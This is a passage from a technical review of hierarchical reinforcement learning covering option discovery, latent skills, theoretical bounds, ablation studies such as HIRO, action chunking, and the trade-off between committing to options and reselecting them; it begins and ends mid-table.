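| 8 | 117 | 122 | 85 |

More options helped just as much when every option lasted one step, so longer actions cannot explain the gain. Liu and Jing trace it to a fault in how the options learn. With the original settings, the update multiplies small differences in value by 250 before they affect the policy. In each state, the option therefore settles on the first action that looks slightly better than average and never tries another. A typical option ended up with a bad action in about 60% of states. Adding options did not improve any single one, but with eight, the chance that all of them chose a bad action in the same state fell to 4%. A little random exploration fixed the fault, and extra options then made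 the results worse.

These experiments cover one algorithm, mostly with its original settings on a small grid, so they reveal little about options from other methods. But they show that a better score with more options is weak evidence that the agent has found useful abstract actions.

### Skills from recordings

If recordings of competent behaviour exist, the agent can look for abstract actions in them. A common approach is to compress each stretch of behaviour into a short code z, called a *latent skill*, from which a second network can reproduce the actions. Training minimises

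−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, z) + α KL(q(z | recording) ‖ p(z))

The first term is small when the code is enough to predict the recorded actions. The KL term measures how far the codes for particular recordings differ from a fixed distribution p(z), and it limits how much each code can store. If α is zero, a code can store its whole recording and will be of little use elsewhere. If α is very large, all recordings get the same code and no distinct skills are learned. After training, a high-level policy can choose a code instead of a primitive action.

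Some methods cut the recordings into pieces of fixed length. *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions* (2026) turns each piece into a stack of discrete codes. The first code gives a rough version of the piece, and the others add detail. With fixed lengths, the agent doesn't have to learn when a skill ends, but a piece may start halfway through one activity and finish halfway through the next. Whether or not the lengths are fixed, the agent finds what people or other agents often did, which may differ from what a new task needs.

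### Skills from language models

A language model can bring in knowledge that is missing from the agent's own experience. In MaestroMotif, which Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues presented in 2025, a designer describes each skill in words. A language model then compares pairs of recorded situations and picks the one that fits the description better. From many such judgements, the system learns a reward r for that skill, such that

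P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ turns the difference into a probability. If situation A has a reward one point higher than B, the model should prefer A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning trains each skill on its reward, and the language model writes code that combines the skills. The researchers tested the system in NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, and reported better performance than existing methods.

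Unlike the language-model agents in a later section, the language model in MaestroMotif does not play the game move by move. MaestroMotif also automates less of the discovery process than the other methods, since a person still decides which skills the agent should have. The benefit is that each skill has a readable description, but if the language model makes a mistaken judgement, that mistake becomes part of the reward.

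### Abstract actions inside a sequence model

A model that learns to predict someone's next action may have to infer that person's goal. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for abstract actions in such models. An autoregressive model predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, as language models do with text. They trained small models from scratch on recordings of expert agents, without labels for goals.

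The experts had to visit coloured cells in a given order. One task used a 7 by 7 grid with eight colours and four walls. In another, the agent controlled the eight joints of a simulated ant. In the grid recordings, the experts visited a sequence of six colours, always in pairs such as 0–1 or 4–5. The test required a sequence of twelve colours, with the pairs in an order that did not occur in the recordings. Visiting a wrong colour ended the attempt, and the agent received a reward only after visiting the last colour correctly.

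The researchers first checked whether the models represented the current subgoal. They trained a simple linear classifier to read it from the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and updates. The classifier became more accurate in the deeper layers and as the expert's movements gave more evidence. The researchers then changed the numbers in the middle of the model:

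e ← e + Ue

Here e is the residual stream, and U is a matrix the researchers trained for one subgoal. Adding this change made the model move towards that subgoal's colour. When the researchers switched matrices in the right order, the models completed the longer test tasks with a high success rate.

That experiment still used subgoal labels. To do without them, they froze the model and trained a second network, the *metacontroller*, to produce the matrices. During this training it could see the whole recording, including what happened later, and it had to improve the model's predictions by means of a short code z. A switch β between 0 and 1 determined how quickly the code changed:

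zₜ = β z̃ₜ + (1 − β) zₜ₋₁

When β is 0, the metacontroller keeps the old code, and when β is 1, it replaces the code with a new proposal z̃. Nothing in the training required β to be near 0 or 1, but it settled close to those values and jumped to 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal, so the metacontroller had found both the abstract actions and their stopping points.

Finally, the researchers replaced the part that could see the future with a policy that chooses codes from past information alone, and trained it with reinforcement learning. This method, which they call *internal RL*, reached a high success rate on both tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same pre-trained model failed, because random variation in single actions produced a success only about once in a million attempts. A policy that picks at random among four reliable abstract actions would get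 six choices in a row right about once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts.

When the metacontroller had to choose a new code at every step, it started with a fairly high success rate but failed to improve. Long actions therefore seem to have helped with credit assignment here, unlike in the option-critic experiments. When the researchers trained the model and metacontroller together, the switch usually fired only once, at the start, and internal RL's success rate stayed close to zero. CompILE, an earlier method that learns latent skills from recordings, also failed.

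The individual codes were less reliable than the overall result might suggest. An ant given the code for a particular colour partway through its run reached that colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the code. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in the recordings, the rate rose from 10% to 24%. The test was demanding because these codes came from random samples in other layouts.

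Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because they built the tasks from reusable subgoals, and they suggest trying larger models and language-model reasoning next. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists an independent implementation of the metacontroller from December 2025 but no results for it.

### When discovery pays for itself

Suppose discovery costs C steps of experience, a flat agent needs F steps to learn each task, and an agent with the discovered options needs H. Discovery saves experience overall once the number of tasks is greater than

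C / (F − H)

If discovery takes 1,000,000 steps and the options cut learning from 200,000 steps to 50,000 for each task, the agent makes up the discovery steps during the seventh task. If the options don't suit the tasks, learning with them can take as many steps as learning without them, in which case the agent never makes up the discovery steps. The same calculation can be done with computing time instead of steps, and the result can be different.

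A single task can be enough if a flat agent would hardly ever find the reward, because F is then very large. Wayfarer discovers its options while learning the game in which it uses them, and its largest gains come in games where rewards are hardest to find. In the four rooms, a flat agent learns quickly, so discovery can save little.

Recordings and pre-trained models can lower C, but only if they already exist. Kobayashi and colleagues' grid model processed about 260 million recorded sequences in training, and the metacontroller processed another 33 million, before internal RL began. That is a lot of training for one coloured-cell puzzle, but much less per task if many later tasks use the same subgoals.

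## Why do abstract actions speed up learning, and when do they not?

Long actions helped Kobayashi and colleagues' agent visit coloured cells in the right order, but made no difference to option-critic in the four-rooms environment. Abstract actions can speed up exploration, pass credit back to earlier decisions faster, or make a policy easier to learn, and an agent may need only one of these benefits or none. Researchers have tried to separate these effects with proofs and with experiments that test the parts of hierarchical agents separately.

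### What the theory promises

*Sample complexity* is how much experience an agent needs before it behaves nearly as well as possible. Brunskill and Li (2014) gave the first formal analysis of it for agents with options in *PAC-inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) explains that the bound on sample complexity depends on the number of actions and the effective horizon. Options should therefore help if they give the agent fewer choices or let it choose less often.

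Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, measure *regret*, the reward an agent misses while it learns compared with what the best policy would have earned. Without constants, logarithms and a term for how much the options vary in length, their upper bound is

regret ≤ D × S × √(A × n)

S is the number of states in which options can start or end, A is the number of options, and n is the number of decisions so far. D is the average number of primitive steps the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this average is largest.

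The four rooms have 104 cells with four moves each, so S√A is 104 × 2 = 208 for a flat agent. If options can start only in the four doorways, with two options in each, S√A falls to 4 × √2, or about 5.7. If each option lasts ten moves, 10,000 moves contain 1,000 decisions, and √n falls from 100 to about 32. With D unchanged, the bound shrinks by a factor of more than 100. The bound only limits how badly learning can go, so the agent won't necessarily learn 100 times faster. This agent also can stop only in doorways.

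A second formula puts a price on such restrictions. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) restates it from Fruit and Lazaric's work:

total regret = regret from learning to choose options + T × (V* − V*_options)

T is the number of primitive steps, V* is the best average reward per step, and V*_options is the best average reward per step that the options allow. The first term's growth slows as the agent learns, but the second term grows at a constant rate. Suppose the best policy earns 0.1 per step and the best policy with options earns 0.095. Suppose also that a flat agent's regret is 5√T, while the regret from learning to choose among the options is only √T.

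| Steps | Regret of the flat agent | Regret with options |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| 640,000 | 4,000 | 800 + 3,200 = 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 |

The options help only for the first 640,000 steps, after which they hold the agent back. Some guarantees don't count the loss from limiting the agent to policies the hierarchy allows. In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026), for example, the agent has to come close to the best of those policies, which usually differs from the best policy without a hierarchy.

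Repetition within a task can also speed up learning. *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a framework by Wen and colleagues (2020) that divides an MDP into smaller ones and defines when two of these are equivalent. If all four rooms had the same layout, an agent that knew this could use what it learned in one room in the other three.

All these savings require someone to supply the structure. Fruit and Lazaric assume a fixed set of options, and Nachum and colleagues object that theoretical results of this kind rely on nearly optimal options, which agents rarely have in practice.

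### How far random exploration gets

Suppose a robot on an open floor takes 1,000 steps of length 1, each in a new random direction. Each step is as likely to undo earlier progress as to add to it, and on average it raises the squared distance from the start by 1. After 1,000 steps, the robot is therefore typically √1,000, or about 32, from where it started.

If the robot holds each direction for ten steps, it makes 100 moves of length 10. Each move adds 100 to the squared distance on average, so the typical distance is √10,000 = 100. A robot that changed direction at every step would need 10,000 steps to get that far. Holding each direction for k steps multiplies the typical distance by √k.

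The gain here comes only from holding each direction for longer, but longer isn't always better. A robot that walks straight for all 1,000 steps gets furthest, but covers only one line across the floor. In a small room, it would spend most of its time pushing against a wall.

### Taking a hierarchical agent apart

In the main controlled study of its time, Nachum and colleagues gave a simulated ant four tasks: walking around a U-shaped corridor, pushing an obstacle aside to reach a target, pushing a small block to a target, and pushing a block to a target in a maze. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the results are averages over five random seeds. HIRO did best, ahead of a version with goal relabelling and an agent with options, while flat agents made almost no progress.

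The researchers tested four explanations for this difference:

- **Longer steps in training:** each high-level update covers many primitive actions, so rewards reach earlier decisions sooner.
- **Longer steps in exploration:** the agent commits to a subgoal for a while, as in the random-walk example.
- **More meaningful actions in training:** it is easier to learn the value of moving to a position than the value of a set of joint forces.
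- **More meaningful actions in exploration:** trying random positions is more useful than trying random joint forces.

HIRO normally sets a subgoal every ten steps and trains its high-level policy on ten-step experiences. To separate the first two explanations, Nachum and colleagues varied the subgoal interval and the training interval independently. A training interval of one step made results much worse in the corridor and obstacle tasks, but any interval above one was enough, and longer ones brought no consistent benefit. The subgoal interval had no visible effect in the corridor, but longer intervals tended to help on the other three tasks. An agent that set a new subgoal at every step still often made progress where flat agents had made almost none, so the length of the actions explains only part of HIRO's advantage.

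Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, with 30% of its training data coming from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. The shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor. If meaningful actions made training easier, it should have fallen behind, because it had to learn the values of joint forces. This performance required *multi-step returns*, which add up the rewards from several recorded steps before relying on an estimated value. Three steps worked best. Multi-step returns alone had not been enough for the flat agents, so the shadow agent also needed HIRO's data.

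The experiment shows that a flat agent can learn these tasks from suitable experience, but it doesn't show what made that experience suitable. Wide exploration may not be the only reason, because the shadow agent also received more examples of success as HIRO improved.

The last experiment addresses this question by changing only how flat agents explore. In *Explore & Exploit*, one flat agent learns to collect the task reward and another learns to reach random positions. At regular intervals, the method randomly picks which agent acts next, choosing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. In *Switching Ensemble*, five flat agents all learn the task, and the method picks one at random to act for each interval. Neither method has a high-level policy, but both use three-step returns and share experience between agents.

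Both methods performed about as well as HIRO, with two exceptions. Explore & Exploit did worse when the ant had to push the block in the maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse when the ant had to push the obstacle aside. Letting one agent act for several steps before switching was almost always better than switching at every step.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage of abstract actions on these tasks came from exploration. Longer training steps mattered only because they produced multi-step returns, and meaningful actions made no important difference to training. Longer actions and more meaningful actions both improved exploration, including for flat agents.

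The successful flat agents kept one feature of a hierarchy, a separate neural network for each policy. Performance fell when the researchers combined these networks into one with several outputs, most of all for HIRO and Explore & Exploit. Explore & Exploit also had a useful goal space from the start, because the designers had chosen the ant's horizontal position as the thing to explore. The experiments therefore show that an agent can do without a high-level policy, but they don't rule out that it needs separate networks or a well-chosen goal space.

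The researchers limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they studied. All their high-level actions lasted a fixed number of steps. They did not test whether skills help an agent learn further tasks, and they note that rarer rewards or more complex environments may require other ways to explore.

### When options slow learning down

Jong, Hester and Stone had reached a similar conclusion about older methods in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They found, according to Nachum and colleagues, that options mainly helped with exploration, and only when the designers used a lot of knowledge about the task. Most of the other gains came from *experience replay*, the reuse of stored experience in training, and flat agents with replay did just as well. The study used grid worlds. Replay has since become standard, so a modern flat agent already has this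 advantage.

Jong and colleagues also found that options can hurt. Klissarov and colleagues cite this work when they warn that a poorly matched hierarchy can lead to extremely bad exploration, slower learning or a worse final policy.

This can happen even when the agent keeps all its primitive actions. Suppose the object is three moves away and only one sequence of moves leads to it. An agent that picks at random among four moves finds that sequence with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Adding two options that lead out of the room lowers the probability to (1/6)³, or 1 in 216, so the agent is less than a third as likely to find the object on a given attempt. If the object were beyond one of the doorways, the same options could make it much easier to find.

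### When exploration cannot be the reason

Offline agents don't explore, so better exploration cannot explain why a hierarchy helps them. In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, De Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) also removed differences in exploration from their comparison, using small environments where the agents stored separate values for each state. They report that hierarchical credit assignment improved performance without help from exploration or generalisation.

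De Vries and colleagues use the hindsight actions introduced by Hierarchical Actor-Critic. Suppose the agent passes through cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a high-level action can last up to three steps. The agent can then treat cell 4 as the subgoal it chose in cell 1, in cell 2 or in cell 3. Credit jumps straight from cell 4 to each of those cells, whatever primitive actions the agent took in between. The number of possible chains of jumps grows very quickly over several high-level actions, so the method keeps only the chains made of the longest allowed jumps.

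For larger tasks, the strongest evidence comes from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether offline agents could solve long tasks if they had enough data. The agents learned from recordings of up to a billion steps, 1,000 times the usual amount. They had to guide a humanoid through a giant maze, solve two large button puzzles and rearrange eight cubes. To exclude other difficulties, the researchers gave the agents exact states instead of camera images and removed test goals that the data might not cover.

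None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. As the data grew, success rates often stopped rising well below 100%. Using neural networks up to 35 times as large helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues tested agents on a chain of states, similar to the one in Jeon and Lee's later work, where a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The data covered every state evenly, so the agents didn't need to explore. As the chain grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance fell faster with one-step updates than with 64-step updates. The one-step agent's values matched its own training targets about as well as the 64-step agent's matched theirs, but they were much further from the true values.

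This can happen because each target contains an estimate and passes on its error. If every update added an error of 0.1 in the same direction, a route of 512 steps would build up an error of about 51. If each update jumped 64 steps, eight updates would cover the route and the error would be 0.8. In the experiment, larger networks, lower learning rates and slower-changing targets helped little or not at all.

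Park and colleagues distinguish this *value horizon* from the *policy horizon*. Even if the values are correct, a policy still has to learn which action suits each combination of state and distant goal. In a maze, the right first step can depend on the entire layout. If a high-level policy picks a nearby subgoal and a low-level policy reaches it, each has a simpler rule to learn.

Separate experiments shortened each of the two horizons. Multi-step returns shorten only the value horizon, and they improved results on many of the tasks without changing the network's size. A hierarchy that only imitates the recordings shortens only the policy horizon, and it helped on a different set of tasks. With eight cubes, agents struggled to succeed at all without a shorter policy horizon. HIQL also shortens only the policy horizon, because its two policies share a value function trained with one-step updates.

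SHARSA, the researchers' own method, shortens both. One network learns to predict states several steps ahead in the recordings. The agent samples some of these predicted states as possible subgoals, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and passes it to a low-level policy that imitates recorded actions. A version of SHARSA was the only method to make meaningful progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. More data did not always improve its results, and using two levels reduces the build-up of errors but doesn't eliminate it.

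A flat agent can also shorten the value horizon, either with multi-step returns or with Jeon and Lee's recursive updates, which beat SHARSA in the humanoid maze. Chung and colleagues point out that in offline learning, multi-step returns use rewards recorded from another agent, whose later actions may differ from those the current policy would take. They instead train a model to predict the state the current policy would reach after any chosen number of steps, without chaining one-step predictions. The case for a hierarchy is stronger for shortening the policy horizon, and SHARSA's lead over the recursive method on the cube tasks is consistent with this.

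### Why distant goals can spoil a policy

Nearby subgoals also help because training an agent on distant goals can make it worse at reaching nearby ones, according to *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026).

Agents trained on distant goals are normally also tested on them, so poor results could come from a bad policy or a hard task. Zhou and colleagues separated the two by testing each policy with an ideal planner that gave it perfect subgoals at a fixed distance. Policies that imitate recordings did much worse on this same test when their training goals had been further away. The performance of policies trained with reinforcement learning declined less, and how much less depended on the training objective. The main results are averages over four tasks with a robot arm.

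The proposed cause is that a distant goal provides little information about the next action. For example, a robot may be recorded moving three cubes to their places in random order, with relabelling picking a later state as the goal. If all three cubes are in place in that state, the goal doesn't show which one the robot moved first.

| Later state used as the goal | Possible first cubes | Information about the first cube |
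|---|---|---|
| One cube in place | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Two cubes in place | 2 | 0.58 bits |
| All three in place | 3 | 0 bits |

Without a goal, three answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Knowing the final arrangement doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because all six orders lead to it.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this information cannot increase as the relabelled goal moves further into the future, provided the recorded agent's choices depend only on the current state. It decreases when different routes merge, which happens when the steps of a task can be done in several orders, as with the cubes, or when an agent makes a mistake and later corrects it.

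A policy trained on many distant goals may learn to ignore the goal. To check this, the study measured how much a small change in the goal or the state altered the chosen action. As training goals moved further away, policies reacted less to the goal and more to the state, even when the goal was close. Mixing in unrelated states as goals had a similar effect and reduced success for every method. Distance alone doesn't determine the damage, because some policies still did well when trained on a few distant goals among many near ones.

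A low-level policy in an agent such as HIQL trains only on nearby subgoals, so it should largely avoid this problem. This would give a hierarchy an advantage unrelated to exploration or errors in the values. But a flat policy can get some of the same benefit. Zhou and colleagues first train a teacher on nearby goals, then train a policy for distant goals to copy how the teacher's actions respond to small changes in its inputs. This improved results across 16 environments, especially in tasks with several objects to arrange.

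### Action chunks

Some agents use long actions without having subgoals or a high-level policy. An *action chunk* is a short sequence of primitive actions that an agent chooses all at once and carries out without reacting to what happens in between. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, combine such chunks with Q-learning in a method called Q-chunking. For chunks of five actions, the update moves the value Q(s, a₁…a₅) towards

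r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁴r₅ + γ⁵Q(s₅, a₆…a₁₀)

Here s₅ is the state after the chunk, and a₆…a₁₀ is the next chunk the policy would choose. Credit moves back five steps per update, as it does with a five-step return, but it goes to the whole chunk instead of only the first action. Suppose a robot in a recording takes a good first step towards a door and then turns back. A five-step return assigns the poor result to the first step, even though the current policy would have continued to the door. Q-chunking assigns it to the whole sequence, including the turn.

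Li and colleagues trained agents on recordings for a million steps, then let them act and learn online for another million. Of the methods they combined with chunks, best-of-N and FQL reached the highest success rates. Best-of-N draws several actions from a network that imitates the recordings and takes the one with the highest value. FQL trains a network to produce high-value actions that stay close to the recorded ones. The table shows average success rates in percent on 25 robot-arm tasks, before and after the online phase.

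| Method | One-step updates | Multi-step returns | Action chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 51 → 63 | 25 → 50 | 52 → 86 |
| FQL | 37 → 58 | 27 → 57 | 38 → 86 |

Chunks were only one percentage point ahead of one-step updates before the online phase, but 23 and 28 points ahead after it. This suggests that exploration played a large part, although the agents also learned from much more data in the online phase. The robot's movements also support this explanation. Early in the online phase, the gripper paused less and visited a wider range of positions when the agent used chunks.

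The content of the chunks also mattered. Adding chunks to another online method, which did not have to stay close to the recorded behaviour, lowered average success from 67% to 61%. Recordings of arms that grasp and move cubes contain useful sequences, whereas most arbitrary sequences of five actions achieve nothing.

Li and colleagues also varied the length of the chunks in FQL on tasks with three cubes. Performance improved as the chunks grew to ten actions. With chunks of 25, the agent learned faster at first but ended up worse, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. The researchers suspect that very long chunks make the agent react too slowly or are too hard to predict. They have no general rule for choosing the length, and they expect chunks to do poorly in tasks that need constant correction.

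### Matching the explanation to the setting

Nachum and colleagues found that a hierarchy barely helped with training, while Park and colleagues found that it helped a great deal. The difference between their tasks can explain much of this. Exploration was the bottleneck in Nachum's ant tasks, where flat agents rarely collected useful experience but needed only three-step returns to learn from it. Exploration could not be the bottleneck in Park's offline tasks, because the recordings already contained the necessary behaviour, but the agents had to combine it over much longer routes. Both studies found that flat agents benefit from multi-step returns.

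Most of these experiments also train an agent for one environment at a time. Offline agents learn to reach many goals in that environment, but they don't have to transfer their skills to a new one. With many related tasks, finding a hierarchy takes less effort per task, and the possible gain is larger. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which the average regret of any agent without the hierarchy grows at least in proportion to 2^(W/2), where W is the length of a stretch that an agent with the hierarchy can cross without planning. For W = 20, that factor is 1,024. But the paper also describes tasks that fit the hierarchy and still force an agent that relies on it to lose an amount proportional to the horizon, so skills learned on related tasks may not suit a new one.

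The source of the abstract actions also matters. The proofs and Sutton and colleagues' doorway experiments start with options supplied to the agent. In Nachum and colleagues' study, the agent learned the low-level policies, but the designers chose what the subgoals described. Q-chunking and SHARSA take their actions and subgoals from recordings, so they depend on those recordings containing useful behaviour. The evidence that abstract actions speed up learning is weakest for agents that start without such help. These agents have to find good abstract actions using the same limited experience that makes the task hard, and Liu and Jing's results with option-critic show that a higher score doesn't prove an agent has found them.

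A fair test of a hierarchy therefore compares it with a strong flat agent trained on the same data, with multi-step returns, exploration that lasts several steps, and separate networks where these help. Many reported gains come from comparisons with flat agents that lacked at least one of these, so they may overstate the hierarchy's contribution.

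## What behaviour does an abstract action space restrict, favour or make riskier?

An agent's *action space* is the set of choices it can make. It affects how fast the agent learns and determines which policies the agent can express. It also influences which of these policies the agent finds first, which matters because training usually stops long before the agent has compared them all.

### What the agent cannot do

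A flat agent in the four rooms picks one of four moves in each of 104 cells, which gives it 4¹⁰⁴ possible policies. An agent that chooses only at the four doorways, between two options at each, has 2⁴ = 16. It cannot learn to stop in the middle of a room, however long it trains, because none of those 16 policies does so.

Leaving policies out can be an advantage. If no option leads to the stairwell, the robot can't decide to go there, though it could still slip and end up there. But a designer who removes bad policies can easily remove some that the agent will need. In an example from Klissarov and colleagues, a ready-made skill for opening doors spares the agent from learning the motor control, but a stuck door may need an unusual push and jiggle that the skill doesn't include. If 2% of doors are stuck and a delivery route has five doors, the robot fails on about 10% of its routes (1 − 0.98⁵).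 More practice at choosing between skills won't lower that figure unless there is a way round the stuck doors.

Adding primitive actions to the list makes the jiggle possible again, but the agent still has to find it. Suppose the robot has eight basic motions and the stuck door needs five of them in the right order. Choosing at random, the robot would find that sequence about once in 8⁵ = 32,768 attempts. The ordinary skill works on 98% of doors, so the robot also has little reason to try anything else.

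### What the agent finds first

The most common way to explore is *ε-greedy*, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Every sequence of actions stays possible, but long departures from the current policy are extremely unlikely. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) shows this effect on an open grid. The agent starts at the top centre, and its current policy is to move straight down until it hits the wall, which ends the episode. With ε at 0.5 or below, the agent almost never left a narrow band around this path. Even with entirely random moves, it took a very long time to reach the bottom corners.

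Their alternative repeats each random action for a random number of steps. An agent that explores this way reaches a much larger part of the grid early on. Both agents can express the same policies, so they differ only in which states, and therefore which rewards, they find first.

Longer actions can also leave states where the agent never gets to choose what to do. On a one-way chain where every option lasts a multiple of k steps, an agent that uses only these options can start a new one only at every kth state, passing through the states in between. Dabney and colleagues note that including all primitive actions is enough to restore full coverage in principle, but that exploration may still be inefficient, because its efficiency depends on how well the options fit the environment.

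### The cost of commitment

An agent is *committed* to an option if it has to finish that option before choosing again. If the door-opening option stops only when the door is open, a committed robot will push against a stuck door forever. A time limit prevents this, but the robot still wastes every step up to the limit.

An option's policy takes the current state as input at every step, so a robot on its way to the east door can walk around a chair if the option has learned to do so. But the robot can't choose a different destination while it is committed to the option. Dietterich's taxi had this problem when its passenger changed destination. An action chunk is more restrictive, because it rules out even the detour.

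Suppose a robot moves one cell per step and chooses its moves in chunks of 20, and a person steps into its path six cells ahead. The number of moves left in the chunk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19. If five or fewer are left, the robot can choose again before it reaches the person. Otherwise it hits the person, which happens in 14 of the 20 cases. With chunks of five moves, it could always choose again in time.

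### Interrupting an option

The agent can avoid much of this cost without learning anything new. While option o is running in state s, Sutton and colleagues compare the value of continuing, Q(s, o), with the value of choosing again, V(s). The agent interrupts the option whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s)

Both values come from the original policy, which assumes that the agent finishes every option. Sutton and colleagues prove that the interrupted policy is at least as good as the original from every state, and strictly better from any state where the agent has some chance of making such a switch later. The proof first considers an agent that interrupts one option and then finishes every later one. This can't lower its expected reward, because it switches only when the alternative has a higher value. The same argument applies at each later option, so the agent can keep interrupting without lowering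 its expected reward.

In one example, an agent crosses a flat area from a start to a goal in steps of length 0.01. It has seven options, each of which heads straight for a landmark and can start only within a certain distance of it. If the agent goes all the way to each landmark, the best route takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark as soon as that looks better, which cuts the corners and reduces the route to 474 steps. The best route with primitive actions takes 425. Interruption removes 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps, and the agent only has to compare a few values it has already calculated.

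The second example is a sliding mass that must go from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings it to rest at position 1, and another brings it to rest at 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. An agent that must finish each option brakes almost to a standstill at 1 before speeding up again, and the whole trip takes over 200 steps. An agent that can interrupt the first option switches to the second while still moving and takes 121 steps.

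The interruption theorem assumes accurate values. An agent that estimates them may switch back and forth because of small errors, which is one reason to penalise switching with a deliberation cost. The guarantee also applies only to the reward used to define those values. If that reward omits something the designer cares about, interruption can make the behaviour worse in that respect.

### Training for one way of acting and using another

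An agent can commit to an abstract action until it ends, or it can *reselect*, meaning that its high-level policy chooses again at every step. It can commit during training, when it acts after training, both times or neither. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) compares all four cases.

In one example, a robot in a grid starts near the bottom right corner and has to reach the top left corner. A large obstacle leaves only a corridor on each side. Each step gives a reward of −1, and every subgoal is exactly five steps away. When the robot enters a bottom corner, it has a 50% chance of being moved further. The left corner moves it two cells up, and the right corner moves it to the top of the right corridor. Without these extra moves, the left route takes 12 steps and the right route takes 14.

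| High-level policy | Finishes every subgoal | Reselects at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for finishing every subgoal | −12 | −11 |
| Best for reselecting at every step | −14 | −8 |

The policy in the first row takes the left route, and its first subgoal is one cell above the left corner. If the corner moves the robot two cells up, a committed robot overshoots the subgoal and walks back down to it, so the trip still takes 12 steps. A robot that can reselect continues upwards and takes 10. The corner moves the robot two cells half the time, so the robot that can reselect averages 11 steps.

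The policy in the second row goes right, where the corner is one step from the start. If the robot jumps to the top of the corridor, it needs five more steps. If it doesn't jump, it steps out of the corner and back in, which costs two steps and gives it another chance. The average time spent on these repeats is

½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = 2 steps

The trip therefore takes 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 steps on average. If the same policy has to finish its subgoals, its first subgoal is halfway up the right corridor. A robot that jumps to the top then has to walk back down to that subgoal, and the trip takes 14 steps with or without the jump.

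The usual hierarchical agent, which commits in both training and use, loses four steps compared with the best case. Liu and Jing attribute one of these to *execution suboptimality*, the loss from running a finished policy with commitment, and the other three to *policy suboptimality*, the loss from having trained for commitment. The −14 result is a reason for developers to be careful, because a policy that is best under one switching rule can do worse than the old policy under another.

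Liu and Jing prove that reselecting at every step is at least as good as any other rule if the high-level policy is optimal for the rule it trained under, the rest of the hierarchy stays fixed, and the hierarchy either has only two levels or lets the top level directly choose everything that the levels below it can choose. The last condition matters because middle levels may pursue rewards of their own. In a deeper hierarchy that violates it, new choices from above can make the agent do worse at the overall task, as a counterexample in the paper shows.

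### What happens in trained agents

The proof concerns optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have. Liu and Jing therefore also tested option-critic in the four rooms with two kinds of random event. In the first, each move had a one in three chance of slipping to a random neighbouring cell, possibly the intended one. In the second, each move had a one in three chance of sending the agent to a random cell anywhere in the grid, with some slipping as well. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal.

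| Random event | Options | Committed in training and use | Reselects only in use | Learns values for reselecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Jump | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jump | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

The agents in the last column still finished their options while collecting data. Only the high-level update changed, to the value of choosing again after one step:

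V(s, o) → r + γ maxₒ′ V(s′, o′)

Agents that reselected options from the start of training did worse in the settings shown. Liu and Jing explain that constant switching interrupts an option before it would end on its own. Another option then chooses the next actions, so the record no longer shows what the first option would have done. Committing to an option until it ends can therefore help an agent learn its options, even if the agent does better without this commitment later.

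Some of the gain in the four rooms may come from weaknesses of option-critic. In their other 2026 paper, the same researchers found that option-critic's original settings often leave each option with a bad action in many states. If these agents had the same fault, reselecting would have helped them get out of bad options as well as react to chance events.

Results with other methods varied. Researchers used Hierarchical Actor-Critic to train a simulated ant with commitment, then let it reselect. Its success rate rose from 49% to 72% in a version of the task with random disturbances, but only from 92% to 94% in the ordinary version. With another option-based method on a simulated running task, the average score rose by 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight, but these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. Reselecting seems to help most where random events often disrupt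 the agent's plans.

### Why sustained exploration can be more dangerous

An exploring agent has to try actions whose results it doesn't yet know. Holding each direction for longer takes it further from its start, as in the earlier random walk, so it can also go much further in a harmful direction before it chooses again. This behaviour may also look purposeful, which can make the mistake harder for an observer to recognise.

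How much this matters depends on where the danger is. Suppose two robots each move left or right at random in a long corridor, with a ledge somewhere to the right of where they start. One picks a new direction at every step, and the other keeps each direction for ten steps. The table shows each robot's chance of falling off the ledge within 100 steps.

| Distance to the ledge | New direction every step | New direction every ten steps |
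|---|---|---|
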